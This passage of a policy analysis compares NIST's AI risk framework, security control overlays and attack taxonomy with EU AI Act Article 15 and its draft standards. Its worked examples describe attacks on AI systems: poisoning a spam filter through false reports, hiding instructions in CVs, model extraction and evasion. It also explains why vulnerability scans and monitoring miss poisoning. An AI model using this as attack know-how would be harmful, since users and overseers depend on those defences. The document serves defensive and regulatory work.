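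NIST separates measurement from decision for security but not for safety. The separation can be defended as sensible, but it is hard to see why security and safety should differ here. The red-team exercises that the Playbook suggests help a little, but they have no pass mark either.

NIST's references on security are less helpful. For guidelines, NIST points readers to its Cybersecurity Framework and its older Risk Management Framework for ordinary computer systems. In an appendix, however, NIST writes that existing guidance cannot "comprehensively address" evasion, model extraction and other attacks on machine learning. Readers concerned about an AI-specific threat are therefore sent to documents that, by NIST's own account, do not fully cover it. There was little else to cite in January 2023. NIST has since expanded its catalogue of attacks and begun work on control overlays, which adapt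 its general security controls to AI systems.

### Third-party components

Now suppose that the email company downloads a free language model and builds its filter on top of it. Four subcategories apply most directly:

- Under GOVERN 6.1, the company has policies on risks from third parties. The only risk spelled out is infringement of intellectual property or other rights.
- Under GOVERN 6.2, it has contingency plans for failures in third-party data or systems "deemed to be high-risk". The company does the deeming.
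- Under MANAGE 3.1, it regularly monitors third-party resources, applies controls and documents them.
- Under MANAGE 3.2, it includes pre-trained models, meaning models that someone has already trained, in its regular monitoring and maintenance.

A company that did all this would be better off, because it would have a fallback filter if it considered the downloaded model high-risk, and somebody would be monitoring the model's performance. But it would have no instruction to check the file's digital signature, ask who trained the model or test it before use. MAP 4.2 calls for identifying controls on third-party components without naming any. Monitoring the model's performance also does little to reveal a backdoor.

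NIST recognizes the problem and describes the difficulties well. The developer of a model and the company using it may measure risk differently and tolerate different levels of it, and the developer may not reveal its methods. But NIST doesn't explain what the buyer should do when a supplier won't answer questions. The Playbook's advice to retire components that exceed the company's risk tolerance doesn't solve this, since the buyer may be unable to measure the risk. Of the audit's three complaints, the one about third-party components seems the best founded here.

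### Risk tolerance

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", but its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The company uses its own risk tolerance to decide how much risk management it needs (GOVERN 1.3), when to consult outsiders (MEASURE 1.3) and whether the system is safe (MEASURE 2.6). The "acceptable limits" in the Playbook that the Guelph auditors disliked also depend on risk tolerance, because in practice a limit is acceptable if it falls within what the company tolerates.

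Two firms can therefore follow the framework and make opposite decisions. For example, two email companies might run the same test on the same filter. Testers open 2,000 fake accounts and mark phishing messages as "not spam". After retraining, the filter lets through 8% of phishing messages instead of 1%. The first company had set its limit at 2%, so it cancels the launch. The second had set its limit at 10%, so it documents the risk, accepts it and launches. Both have recorded a tolerance, evaluated security, decided whether to launch and chosen a response from NIST's list.

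NIST says an organisation should stop developing and deploying an AI system when severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and resume only once it can manage the risk. But the organisation still decides whether extra phishing counts as significant harm.

Both decisions could be right. Different limits make sense if the first company serves hospitals and the second filters messages for a chess club, but they are harder to defend if the companies serve the same kind of customer.

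Risk tolerance is also a difficult concept to apply here because it comes from general risk management, where a firm often decides which of its own losses it can bear. A company that buys too little fire insurance mostly risks its own money, but the second email company is risking the savings of customers who never agreed to the 10%. NIST recognises that the remaining risk falls on users, and under MANAGE 1.4 the company documents it for them and for buyers of the system. A business customer might read such a document and choose another provider, but most people with an email account would not.

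### NIST's reasons for leaving terms open

NIST has a strong case for writing the framework without fixed limits, because it is voluntary and covers every sector and every type of AI, from hiring tools to video compression. A limit strict enough for a medical device would be far too strict for a film recommender, and one loose enough to suit both would be too weak to protect people.

NIST also wants companies to follow the limits that laws, regulators and professional bodies have already set, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance only where none exist. This is a sensible division of labour, since a banking regulator knows more about banks than NIST does. The OCC, which regulates national banks in the US, can also inspect them, which NIST cannot. Its supervisory framework, OCC (2026), shows how the division can work. It gives examiners illustrative risk tiers for banks' use of AI (now "Super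 Intelligence") and a section on third-party and vendor risk.

In 2023 NIST saw no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. A numeric threshold chosen then might have given companies false confidence, because there was no agreed way to test whether a system met it. NIST's argument this June for continuous monitoring and updating adds to the case against fixed thresholds. The framework already calls for testing before launch and regularly afterwards.

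These are good reasons not to set the same numbers for every company, but weaker reasons for leaving out procedures. NIST could have suggested that every company write down a measurable limit of its own choosing, the attacks it tested against and the person who approved the result. MAP 1.5 comes close, but a company can satisfy it by documenting that its tolerance for security risk is "low".

Many of the outcomes in NIST's framework are processes, such as evaluating something, documenting it or putting a policy in place. The usual defense of flexible standards, that they should fix the outcome and let engineers choose the means, therefore justifies less of the framework's vagueness than it seems to. A bridge standard can require the bridge to carry 40 tonnes and let the engineer choose steel or concrete. If it were written like many of NIST's outcomes, the engineer would choose the load as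 well.

The framework's reliance on other authorities also works better in some sectors than in others. Banks have examiners, but an email company has no close equivalent for the security of its spam filter. Even in finance, no regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, according to a consultancy's handbook, Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026). NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not be "yet readily applicable" where people have not settled how much risk is tolerable, and AI security has many such cases.

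Nor did NIST have evidence in 2023 that the framework made AI systems more trustworthy. It left the evaluation of effectiveness to future work.

### Profiles and the Generative AI Profile

The rest of NIST's defence is that profiles supply the missing detail. A profile adapts the framework to a setting, such as hiring, or to a technology. Companies can write their own, and NIST prescribes no template, so a company's profile may be as vague as the framework. The profiles that NIST writes are more promising, but they have come slowly. In April 2026, more than three years after the framework came out, NIST was still developing one for sectors such as energy, water and transport, according to *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* by ANSI, the body that coordinates American standards.

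The main finished example is the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, published in July 2024. NIST says it covers risks created or made worse by systems that produce text, images or other content. According to the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, the profile lists 12 risks, including "Information Security" and "Value Chain and Component Integration". Each suggested action has its own identifier, belongs to a subcategory of the framework and lists the risks it addresses. A company worried about a supplier can therefore look up the actions for that risk. This is a clear improvement on GOVERN 6.1, which gives only one example, about intellectual property.

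The profile also extended coverage of attacks to prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. A company building a chatbot no longer has to identify poisoning as a risk on its own. But the profile isn't intended for makers of traditional spam filters, which sort messages rather than generate content, even though poisoning is one of the oldest attacks on such filters.

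The profile still leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. On its page *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST presents the profile's actions as a way to manage risk in line with an organisation's "goals and priorities". The two email companies could both run the suggested tests and still disagree about whether 8% is acceptable. The suggested actions also give a buyer no power to make a supplier disclose what went into a model.

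### When a law refers to a voluntary text

A law can give a voluntary document legal force without changing its wording. The Ohio law on data breaches described earlier did this for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, does something similar for AI. The Texas act bans certain AI practices, such as building a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

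The profile is voluntary in Texas, but a company sued by the state's attorney general now has a good reason to show that it followed it. However, "substantially complies" is difficult to apply to a list of suggestions. Suppose a company recorded a very high risk tolerance and kept within it. If a judge accepts the company's figure, the company has in effect written the test for its own defence, which makes the defence too easy. If the judge rejects the figure, the judge needs another, perhaps based on what similar companies do. The company then learns the limit only after the event, without the certainty that such a defence is supposed to give.

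Regulators can have the same effect less formally. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) expects that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, which is also voluntary, may become a benchmark regulators use to judge whether a company took enough care.

The same problem arises in contracts, where it is easier to fix. If a hospital's contract requires only that a supplier follow the AI RMF, the supplier can comply by producing documents. The hospital can avoid this by writing its own limits and tests into the contract. It then uses the framework much as NIST intended, with the customer supplying the specifics. A small clinic buying a standard product may lack the expertise or bargaining power to do this.

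### The revision

NIST is revising the framework, but by December 2026 it had apparently not replaced or renamed version 1.0. No draft of version 1.1 or 2.0 had appeared by April, according to ai-era.pages.dev. The consultancy's guide for financial firms still treated 1.0 as current in October.

The revision may do little for security. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, the web version of the framework's opening, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. GOVERN 3, a category on workforce diversity, is an obvious target. None of the listed changes concerns attacks, suppliers or risk tolerance, though NIST is free to make others.

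In 2023, NIST planned to update the Playbook frequently and to incorporate users' comments twice a year, which would have made it the natural place for new countermeasures. According to a notice on the Playbook, NIST will now update it after revising the framework. Texas law refers to the latest version of the Generative AI Profile, so by revising the profile, NIST could also change what counts as a defence in Texas without a vote by the state's legislature.

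## NIST's security controls and attack taxonomy for AI

For security, the AI Risk Management Framework refers readers to NIST's guidance on ordinary computer systems, which NIST considers incomplete for attacks on machine learning. Since 2025, NIST has been trying to fill that gap by adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI instead of writing a new one. If that approach is right, most of the missing countermeasures already exist, and AI teams lack an explanation of how to apply them.

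### SP 800-53 and its blanks

NIST's catalogue of security controls is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. It has more than a thousand entries in 20 families, counting optional additions called control enhancements. For example, AC-06 is the sixth control in the access control family, and SA-11(02) is the second enhancement of the eleventh control in the family on acquiring systems and services.

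NIST describes the controls as "flexible and customizable". Much of this flexibility comes from organisation-defined parameters, which are blanks, such as a frequency or threshold, that each organisation fills in and records. For example, AC-07 requires an organisation to limit consecutive failed logins within a set period, but the organisation chooses both the limit and the period. A tax office might choose three attempts in 15 minutes.

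Unlike the AI framework, SP 800-53 is compulsory for some of its users. A US law called FISMA requires federal agencies to apply it to their information systems, including those run by contractors. National security systems have their own rules, and private companies with no federal work don't have to use the catalogue. An agency first rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm a breach could do. It then adjusts the starting set of controls, called a baseline, that NIST publishes for that level. Assessors test the controls, a senior official authorises the system before it goes into use, and the agency's inspector general evaluates the security programme every year.

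### The case for adapting it

NIST wrote in its slides for a public meeting, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), that the controls for AI will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". The agency was more cautious in its 2025 concept paper, which MeriTalk quotes, calling AI systems "predominantly software" but adding that they bring different security challenges and risks from those of traditional software.

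An AI model is a file on a server, and stealing one takes much the same methods as stealing customer records, so encryption and access control work against both kinds of theft. Agencies already have staff who know NIST's control catalogue and assessors who know how to test the controls. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, described the work on AI guidelines as "not a rip and replace" in Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

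Attacks are harder to address when they use channels an organisation has to keep open, such as the spam filter's "not spam" button. The catalogue's control for checking inputs, SI-10, would not stop a false spam report, because the report is a valid input. Its control for detecting unauthorised changes to software and data, SI-07, would detect a model file swapped after delivery but not training data poisoned a year earlier. Adding the word "model" to a control's explanation would not be enough to cover these attacks.

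### MITRE's earlier mapping

Kressel and colleagues tried the approach before NIST's project began. They started with attacks from ATLAS, MITRE's public database of techniques against AI systems, and looked for controls in SP 800-53 that would address them. They divided an AI system into four elements: the environment (networks, servers and storage), the platform (the operating system and other software), the model, and the data used for training and tuning. Each risk has to be addressed in at least one element, and the right questions to ask about a control often differ between elements.

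For instance, an assessor checking access control might ask who can log in to the servers and who can add examples to the training data. With a spam filter, every customer can add examples. *SAFE-AI* contains sets of interview questions and answers for this purpose. Kressel and colleagues also discuss residual risk, which remains after the controls are in place and which the organisation has to accept, transfer or manage in some other way.

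They are least satisfied with how the controls serve organisations that acquire a model from someone else. Vendors of commercial language models do not describe their huge training datasets well, so a buyer cannot tell what went into the model. Inspecting the model doesn't help much because models are "essentially opaque". The provenance control in SP 800-53, SR-04, calls for a record of where components came from, but a buyer whose supplier won't discuss its training data can only record the data's origin as unknown. Sensitive information that a model has absorbed is another weak spot, because controls that apply to files and databases no longer cover a patient's record once it is in the model's weights.

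OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* is a newer and broader mapping, which connects 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. Such mappings save security teams a lot of reading, but they show only that someone thought a control was relevant to a vulnerability. The control may stop the attack, slow it slightly or do nothing.

### The overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

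A control overlay is a set of controls selected from a general catalogue and adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* calls overlays "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and guidance. NIST announced its AI overlays in August 2025 under the name COSAiS, and plans to cover predictive AI, generative AI, agents and the work of AI developers. Predictive AI sorts, scores or forecasts, as a spam filter does. Agents take actions, such as running programs or sending email, with little supervision.

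NIST does not seem to have published a draft of any of the overlays yet. It first aimed to publish one early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target to between April and June, and in May Pillitteri expected the draft on predictive AI in the summer and the one on agents by early autumn. When NIST renamed the project COSIS on 20 October, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the concept paper and an outline from January.

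That outline, NIST (2026), covers predictive AI and includes worked text for 11 controls. It assumes the organisation already runs a complete security programme and has implemented the whole moderate baseline. This suits a federal agency, but a start-up would have to implement a few hundred controls and enhancements before the overlay became useful.

| Document | What it covers | State in early December 2026 |
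|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, Revision 5 | Information systems in general | Final (2020), minor release in August 2025 |
| IR 8605, overview and method | All the AI overlays | Outline (January 2026) |
| IR 8605A, overlay | Predictive AI | Outline with 11 sample controls (January 2026) |
| IR 8605B, C and D, overlays | Generative AI, AI developers, agents | Planned |
| IR 8596, Cyber AI Profile | Securing AI, using AI in defence, resisting attacks that use AI | Preliminary draft (December 2025) |
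| AI 100-2 E2025, taxonomy | Attacks on predictive and generative AI | Final (March 2025) |
| SP 2400-102 E2026, taxonomy | The same field, with a focus on agents | Public draft (9 November 2026) |

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is more general. It takes the outcomes in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework and adds AI considerations and a proposed priority to each. For example, one outcome is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. The profile adds that AI systems may need their own identities, so that staff can trace an action to the system that took it, and refers readers to the matching controls in SP 800-53.

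Many people who commented on the preliminary draft wanted more about agents. At the May meeting, NIST offered three ways to add it: a separate section, additions throughout, or changes to selected outcomes. A mock-up of the second option advised organisations to keep an agent's passwords and keys in a secure store, not in its code or prompts. The advice is useful but, like the rest of the profile, optional. The catalogue comes closer than the profile to setting requirements on which an assessor can fail an organisation, and the overlays are supposed to connect it to AI.

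Even the overlays will not be binding by themselves. NIST says organisations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. A federal agency would have to follow SP 800-53 for its AI system, but it could ignore the overlay's advice on how to do so unless the White House budget office or the agency's leadership made the overlay compulsory.

### One control, step by step

RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, is the only one of the 11 samples in which NIST proposes a value for a blank, so it is the best one to follow in detail. Suppose a federal agency runs a system from one of the outline's use cases, which reads job applications, predicts which candidates will succeed and learns from later interviews and hires. The last row of the table is invented.

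| Layer | Text, in short | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| General control | Scan at a frequency that the organisation defines, and whenever someone reports a relevant new vulnerability | Whether the agency recorded a frequency and kept to it |
| Value proposed in the overlay | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation defines from a risk assessment | Whether a scan followed deployment and each change that the agency called significant |
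| Discussion added by the overlay | Consider how to include machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries and model files | Very little, because this is advice |
| The agency's own entry | Scan every 30 days and after every retraining | Whether there is a dated report for each month and each retraining |

The overlay improves on the general text of RA-05, which would let the agency scan once a year and retrain its model 50 times between scans. The overlay's value also requires scans at deployment and after significant changes, which fits the continuous monitoring that NIST argued for in June.

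However, the value that fills the blank still lets the agency define the interval. It also leaves the word "significant" undefined, a flaw that Stevens and colleagues found in the American tax rules. An agency that considered weekly retraining routine could skip the scan each time.

RA-05 has other blanks that the outline doesn't address, including how quickly the organisation must fix the flaws it finds. NIST could have proposed a deadline, as FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has done for ordinary software. FedRAMP's baselines under the current revision of the catalogue call for monthly scans and allow 30 days to fix high-risk flaws.

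A more serious problem is that the scan itself can miss poisoning. The outline links RA-05 to two kinds of poisoning in NIST's taxonomy, but an ordinary scanner compares installed software with lists of known flaws, so it would detect an outdated machine learning library. Some newer scanners also look for program code hidden in model files. Neither kind would detect that the recruitment model had learned from corrupted examples to favour graduates of one college, because nothing in the file is out of date or malicious as code. The agency could scan every 30 days, keep perfect records and pass its assessment, and still have a poisoned model.

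Parameters leave a control's wording vague, but they require someone at the agency to choose a value and write it down. "At organization-defined intervals" is no more precise than "regularly", the first section's example of an unenforceable control. Once the agency sets the interval at 30 days, however, an assessor can count the reports. An interval of five years would also comply with the text, but the official who signs the authorisation could see the figure and refuse to sign, and an inspector general could ask who judged it reasonable.

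A control that requires a company to state a number is more specific than the AI framework's approach to risk tolerance, under which a company can just write "low." Disagreements are also easier to settle, because a customer or regulator who dislikes the number can demand a different one without rewriting the control.

### How far the other samples stretch

The January outline is weak evidence that existing controls are enough once NIST has adapted them. NIST's template allows an overlay to change a control's wording, propose values for its blanks or add to its discussion. All 11 samples add discussion, only RA-05 proposes a value, and none changes the wording. The discussion in SP 800-53 is explanatory, so an agency does not fail a control by disregarding it.

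The choice of controls matters more than the commentary, because six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline. An agency following the overlay would take on six controls that it could otherwise skip. One is SA-15(01), under which an agency requires the developer to define quality metrics at the start and later provide evidence of meeting them. The outline suggests that the metrics include resilience against known types of attack, and says models "are not expected to be deployed unless they meet" the metrics.

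SA-15(01), as the outline reads it, comes close to supplying the pass mark missing from MEASURE 2.7, the security subcategory in the AI framework. An email company, for example, would still choose its own limit on how many phishing messages its spam filter may let through after an attack, but it would have to state that limit in advance and keep the filter out of service if the filter exceeded it.

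In other samples, the control fits the AI threat poorly. SC-05(03) requires tools to detect denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker overwhelms a system so that others can't use it. The outline's discussion extends the control to poisoning, in which an attacker uses data to corrupt a model. An agency that could detect floods of traffic would satisfy the control as written but have no defence against a few hundred corrupted training examples. Here NIST would do better to change the requirement or write a new control than to add poisoning to the notes of an old one.

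The old control text applies more easily to extraction. SC-07(10) requires an organisation to prevent information from leaking out and to test for leaks at a frequency it defines. According to the outline, an AI system may leak information through normal use of the application, such as when someone extracts training data by asking questions. A tester who reads this will know to question the model as well as watch the network. But NIST again leaves the frequency open, saying only that it may depend on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is.

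The outline is least convincing on third-party components. SA-11(02) calls for developers to model threats and analyse vulnerabilities, and the outline assumes that the methods are consistent whether the agency trained the model or bought it from a vendor. An agency with a large contract may be able to insist on this, but one that downloads a free model cannot, and it will often have no way of knowing which methods the developer used, if any. The assumption therefore overlooks the problem that Kressel and colleagues considered most difficult.

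NIST presents the 11 controls as illustrations and names 48 others that it may include. The 48 include controls for provenance, component authenticity, input and output checks, and differential privacy. NIST also asked reviewers to point out gaps that would need controls from outside SP 800-53, so it has not ruled out that the catalogue is incomplete. None of the 11 controls refers to the taxonomy's entries on backdoor poisoning, so that would be a reasonable place to look for a gap.

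A finished overlay might be much better than the outline. For now, the claim that adapted controls will suffice is strongest for model theft, file tampering and excessive access, mostly unproven for poisoning and evasion, and weaker still for agents. NIST says its centre then known as CAISI received more than 500 responses to a request for information on agent security. The agency intends to use them in the agent overlay, which was last in the planned order of release.

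### The taxonomy

Drafters need to agree on what an attack is before they can adapt a control to it. According to NIST's summary of the January workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, participants raised the need for a consistent AI taxonomy and for specific, risk-based guidance. NIST AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue of attacks, addresses the first need. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

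The 2025 edition distinguishes between attacks that are often confused. Targeted poisoning, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger and makes the model err on specific inputs the attacker chose. In a direct prompting attack, the user is the attacker, whereas in indirect prompt injection, as in the GhostJacking demonstration, an outsider plants the instructions and the user may be the victim.

The taxonomy gives each attack a code, which a contract can cite to specify the tests it requires. If a contract requires tests for "adversarial attacks", a supplier can run a few altered images through the model and claim to have complied. Citing the code for indirect prompt injection leaves less room to dispute which attack the supplier must test. The overlay outline also uses these codes to link controls to attacks.

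The taxonomy also describes mitigations and their limits. Three main approaches have worked reasonably well against evasion. Adversarial training trains the model on altered examples. Randomised smoothing takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input. Formal verification proves mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change the answer. All three need extra computing power and tend to lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and each protects against only certain kinds of alteration. For example, camera software trained on images with slight digital noise may still be fooled by a printed pattern on a jacket.

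The loss of accuracy makes it hard to set a standard for defences against evasion. A rule that required the strongest available defence could make a medical scanner worse at finding tumours even when nobody is attacking it. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and the right amount will differ between a scanner and a content filter.

NIST released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. Its five authors include researchers from NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and the voice AI company ElevenLabs. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. NIST says it has a separate index of these attacks so that other documents can refer to them precisely. The definitions for agents may change before the final version.

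Neither edition of the taxonomy requires anything. Vassilev and colleagues write that the terms "are meant to inform other standards and future practice guides". The taxonomy contains no "shall", sets no thresholds and gives no one obligations, so a company cannot conform to it or violate it. A standard that requires suppliers to test for evasion can cite the taxonomy's code to make clear which attack it means, but it must still set how strong the attack should be, how many errors the model may make and who reviews the results.

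## Article 15 of the EU AI Act and the standards meant to specify it

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires some companies to defend their systems, which NIST's taxonomy does not. Article 15 of the Act lists several of the same attacks as the taxonomy but contains no tests or error limits. European standards bodies are supposed to supply those in harmonised standards, but the cybersecurity standard was still a draft in December 2026.

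### The wording of paragraph 5

Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications. Paragraph 1 requires them to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 5 deals with attacks.

Its first sentence requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Under the second, technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The third sentence, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full, adds that the solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five things:

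- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components that go into the training
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or evasion)
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting training data
- model flaws

Article 15 is far more specific than NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and, unlike ALTAI's questions about attacks, it is binding. It does not mention prompt injection, though prompt injection arguably counts as an input designed to make the model err.

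"Where appropriate" determines whether a company needs a measure, and "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" determines how good the measure has to be. Suppose a firm sells recruitment software that reads job applications and predicts which candidates will succeed. If it trained the model once on its own records, it could argue that constant monitoring for poisoned data is unnecessary. If it retrains every week on results that its customers send in, that argument is much weaker. Between these cases, two competent firms could read the same sentence and reach opposite conclusions. The Act, which carries fines, therefore contains an ambiguous specification as the first section defines it.

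The Commission's own summary of the article leaves out "where appropriate" when it describes the measures against attacks, which makes the duty look firmer than it is. (The Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.)

"Unauthorised third parties" is also unclear, because "unauthorised" could refer to access or to the manipulation. A job applicant who hides instructions in white text on a CV has permission to upload the CV, so the first sentence covers this attack only if "unauthorised" refers to the manipulation. That reading fits better, because the article goes on to list malicious inputs, which usually arrive through channels that have to stay open.

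Machine learning researchers use "robustness" more broadly than the Act does. They apply it both to accidental changes, such as a camera encountering fog for the first time, and to deliberate attacks. The Act puts accidents under robustness in paragraph 4 and attacks under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. Paragraph 2 has the Commission encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity, so it could leave out benchmarks for evasion attacks, which researchers would call robustness tests. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) finds shortcomings in these provisions and argues that legal and research terms should be brought closer together before standards bodies settle the measurements.

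### Who must comply, who checks, and the fines

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses including CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring, remote biometric identification and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The email company's spam filter from earlier sections is not among them, so Article 15 does not apply to it. The duties fall mainly on the provider, which is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

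Under Article 43, most providers of stand-alone systems carry out their own conformity assessment. The recruitment firm would write the technical documentation, check its system against the law, sign a declaration and start selling, without any outside review of the model. Biometric systems are the main exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or an official substitute, and otherwise need an independent body to do it. If AI is part of a product that already needs an outside check, as many medical devices do, that check also covers the AI requirements.

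After a system goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and order the provider to fix or withdraw it. Article 99 caps fines for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small companies the lower amount applies, so a recruitment firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000.

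No authority can yet fine anyone for breaching Article 15. Its requirements were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The delay gives the standards committee time to publish its standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

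### How a harmonised standard fills in "appropriate"

In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how a harmonised standard comes about. For the AI Act, the steps are these:

1. The Commission sends a request. It first asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, and amended the request in 2025. It did not ask ETSI, which has its own AI security standard.
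2. A committee writes a draft. CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for this in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft.
4. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies vote on it.
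5. The Commission checks the result against the Act and its own request.
6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

The last step produces the presumption of conformity in Article 40. Suppose an authority asks the recruitment firm to prove that hidden text in a CV cannot raise a candidate's score. If the firm has followed a cited standard, it can cite the relevant clauses and hand over its test reports. The authority would then have to show that the firm departed from the standard or that the system breaks the law anyway. Without a cited standard, the firm would first have to persuade the authority that it had tested the right attacks and set a sensible limit on errors. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence, since the provider must still comply with the law.

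The presumption of conformity also holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*.

On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The standard supports Article 17, which requires high-risk providers to run a quality management system. The Commission had decided that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose. If a recruitment firm follows EN 18286, the resulting presumption of conformity covers how it manages its work, but not whether its model can withstand an attack.

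### The draft on cybersecurity

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. A working group of JTC 21 wrote it, and the public enquiry ran from 15 May to mid-July 2026. It does not seem to have reached a formal vote since.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) follows the law's list closely. Its longest clause covers the five threats in turn, with separate subclauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each one, 25 in all. The committee defines "control" more narrowly than others in this field do, as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. For a poisoned recruitment model, a control might be to send every rejection to a human until the firm has retrained the model.

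A separate clause on testing has subclauses on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, red-teaming, the events in a system's life that trigger a test, and how much the tester should assume an attacker knows. That assumption can change a test's result, since an attacker who has the model's weights can usually find a damaging input much faster than one who can only send questions. The clause also covers more than the vulnerability scan in NIST's overlay outline, which a poisoned model could pass.

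The committee defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately, but it covers threats to generative models in a single undivided subclause of about a page. Each of the other threats gets two or three pages.

According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution is adequate. If the finished text includes them, it will answer the complaint about vague terms better than anything NIST has published. It may not, because the contents list puts the subclause on acceptance criteria on the same page as four other headings. That leaves room for a rule on how providers should set their criteria, but hardly for separate error limits for hiring software, exam scoring and credit checks. A free sample of the draft stops partway through the definitions, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the full text from €149.80.

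The definitions are also loosely worded in places. For example, they define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which hardly describes a printed pattern covering half a jacket. The broader definition of model evasion would probably cover such an attack, so this gap has limited effect.

The introduction contains a more serious loophole. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider may use alternative measures if it can justify them in its technical documentation. This is sensible because many defences are immature, but it also lets a provider replace the standard's measure with its own and still claim to have followed the standard. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes the criteria that the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable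 way. The Commission probably could not apply these criteria strictly and accept the allowance for alternative measures without narrowing it.

The draft standard on risk management leaves providers a similar choice. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, so each provider decides what those criteria are.

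| Text | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(5) | Five threats and five kinds of measure | Which measures, how strong, and when a provider can omit them |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Headings for measures against each threat, tests and records | When a provider can substitute its own measures |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | That a provider must have criteria for acceptable risk | The criteria |
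| The provider's documentation | The measures, limits and test results for one system | Whether an authority will agree |

The provider may therefore end up defining "appropriate" for itself, much as companies set their own risk tolerance under NIST's framework. Under the Act, however, the provider has to write down its reasons, and an authority that finds them poor can reject them and impose a fine. This is an improvement, although the authority will usually see the documentation only after the system has gone on sale.

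The draft also covers only part of Article 15(5), because CEN-CENELEC limit it to AI-specific threats and leave conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The first sentence of Article 15(5) covers an attacker who steals an administrator's password and changes the recruitment model's outputs, but following the standard would give no presumption of conformity on password security. Under the Act's recital on cybersecurity, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also take the underlying computer infrastructure into account.

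The timetable is tight but feasible. CEN-CENELEC's quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, went out to enquiry on 30 October 2025, and its citation was announced just under a year later. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be cited in May 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk duties apply. This forecast is weak, though, because it rests on one example, and attack testing is probably harder to agree on than management procedures.

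### Working without the standard

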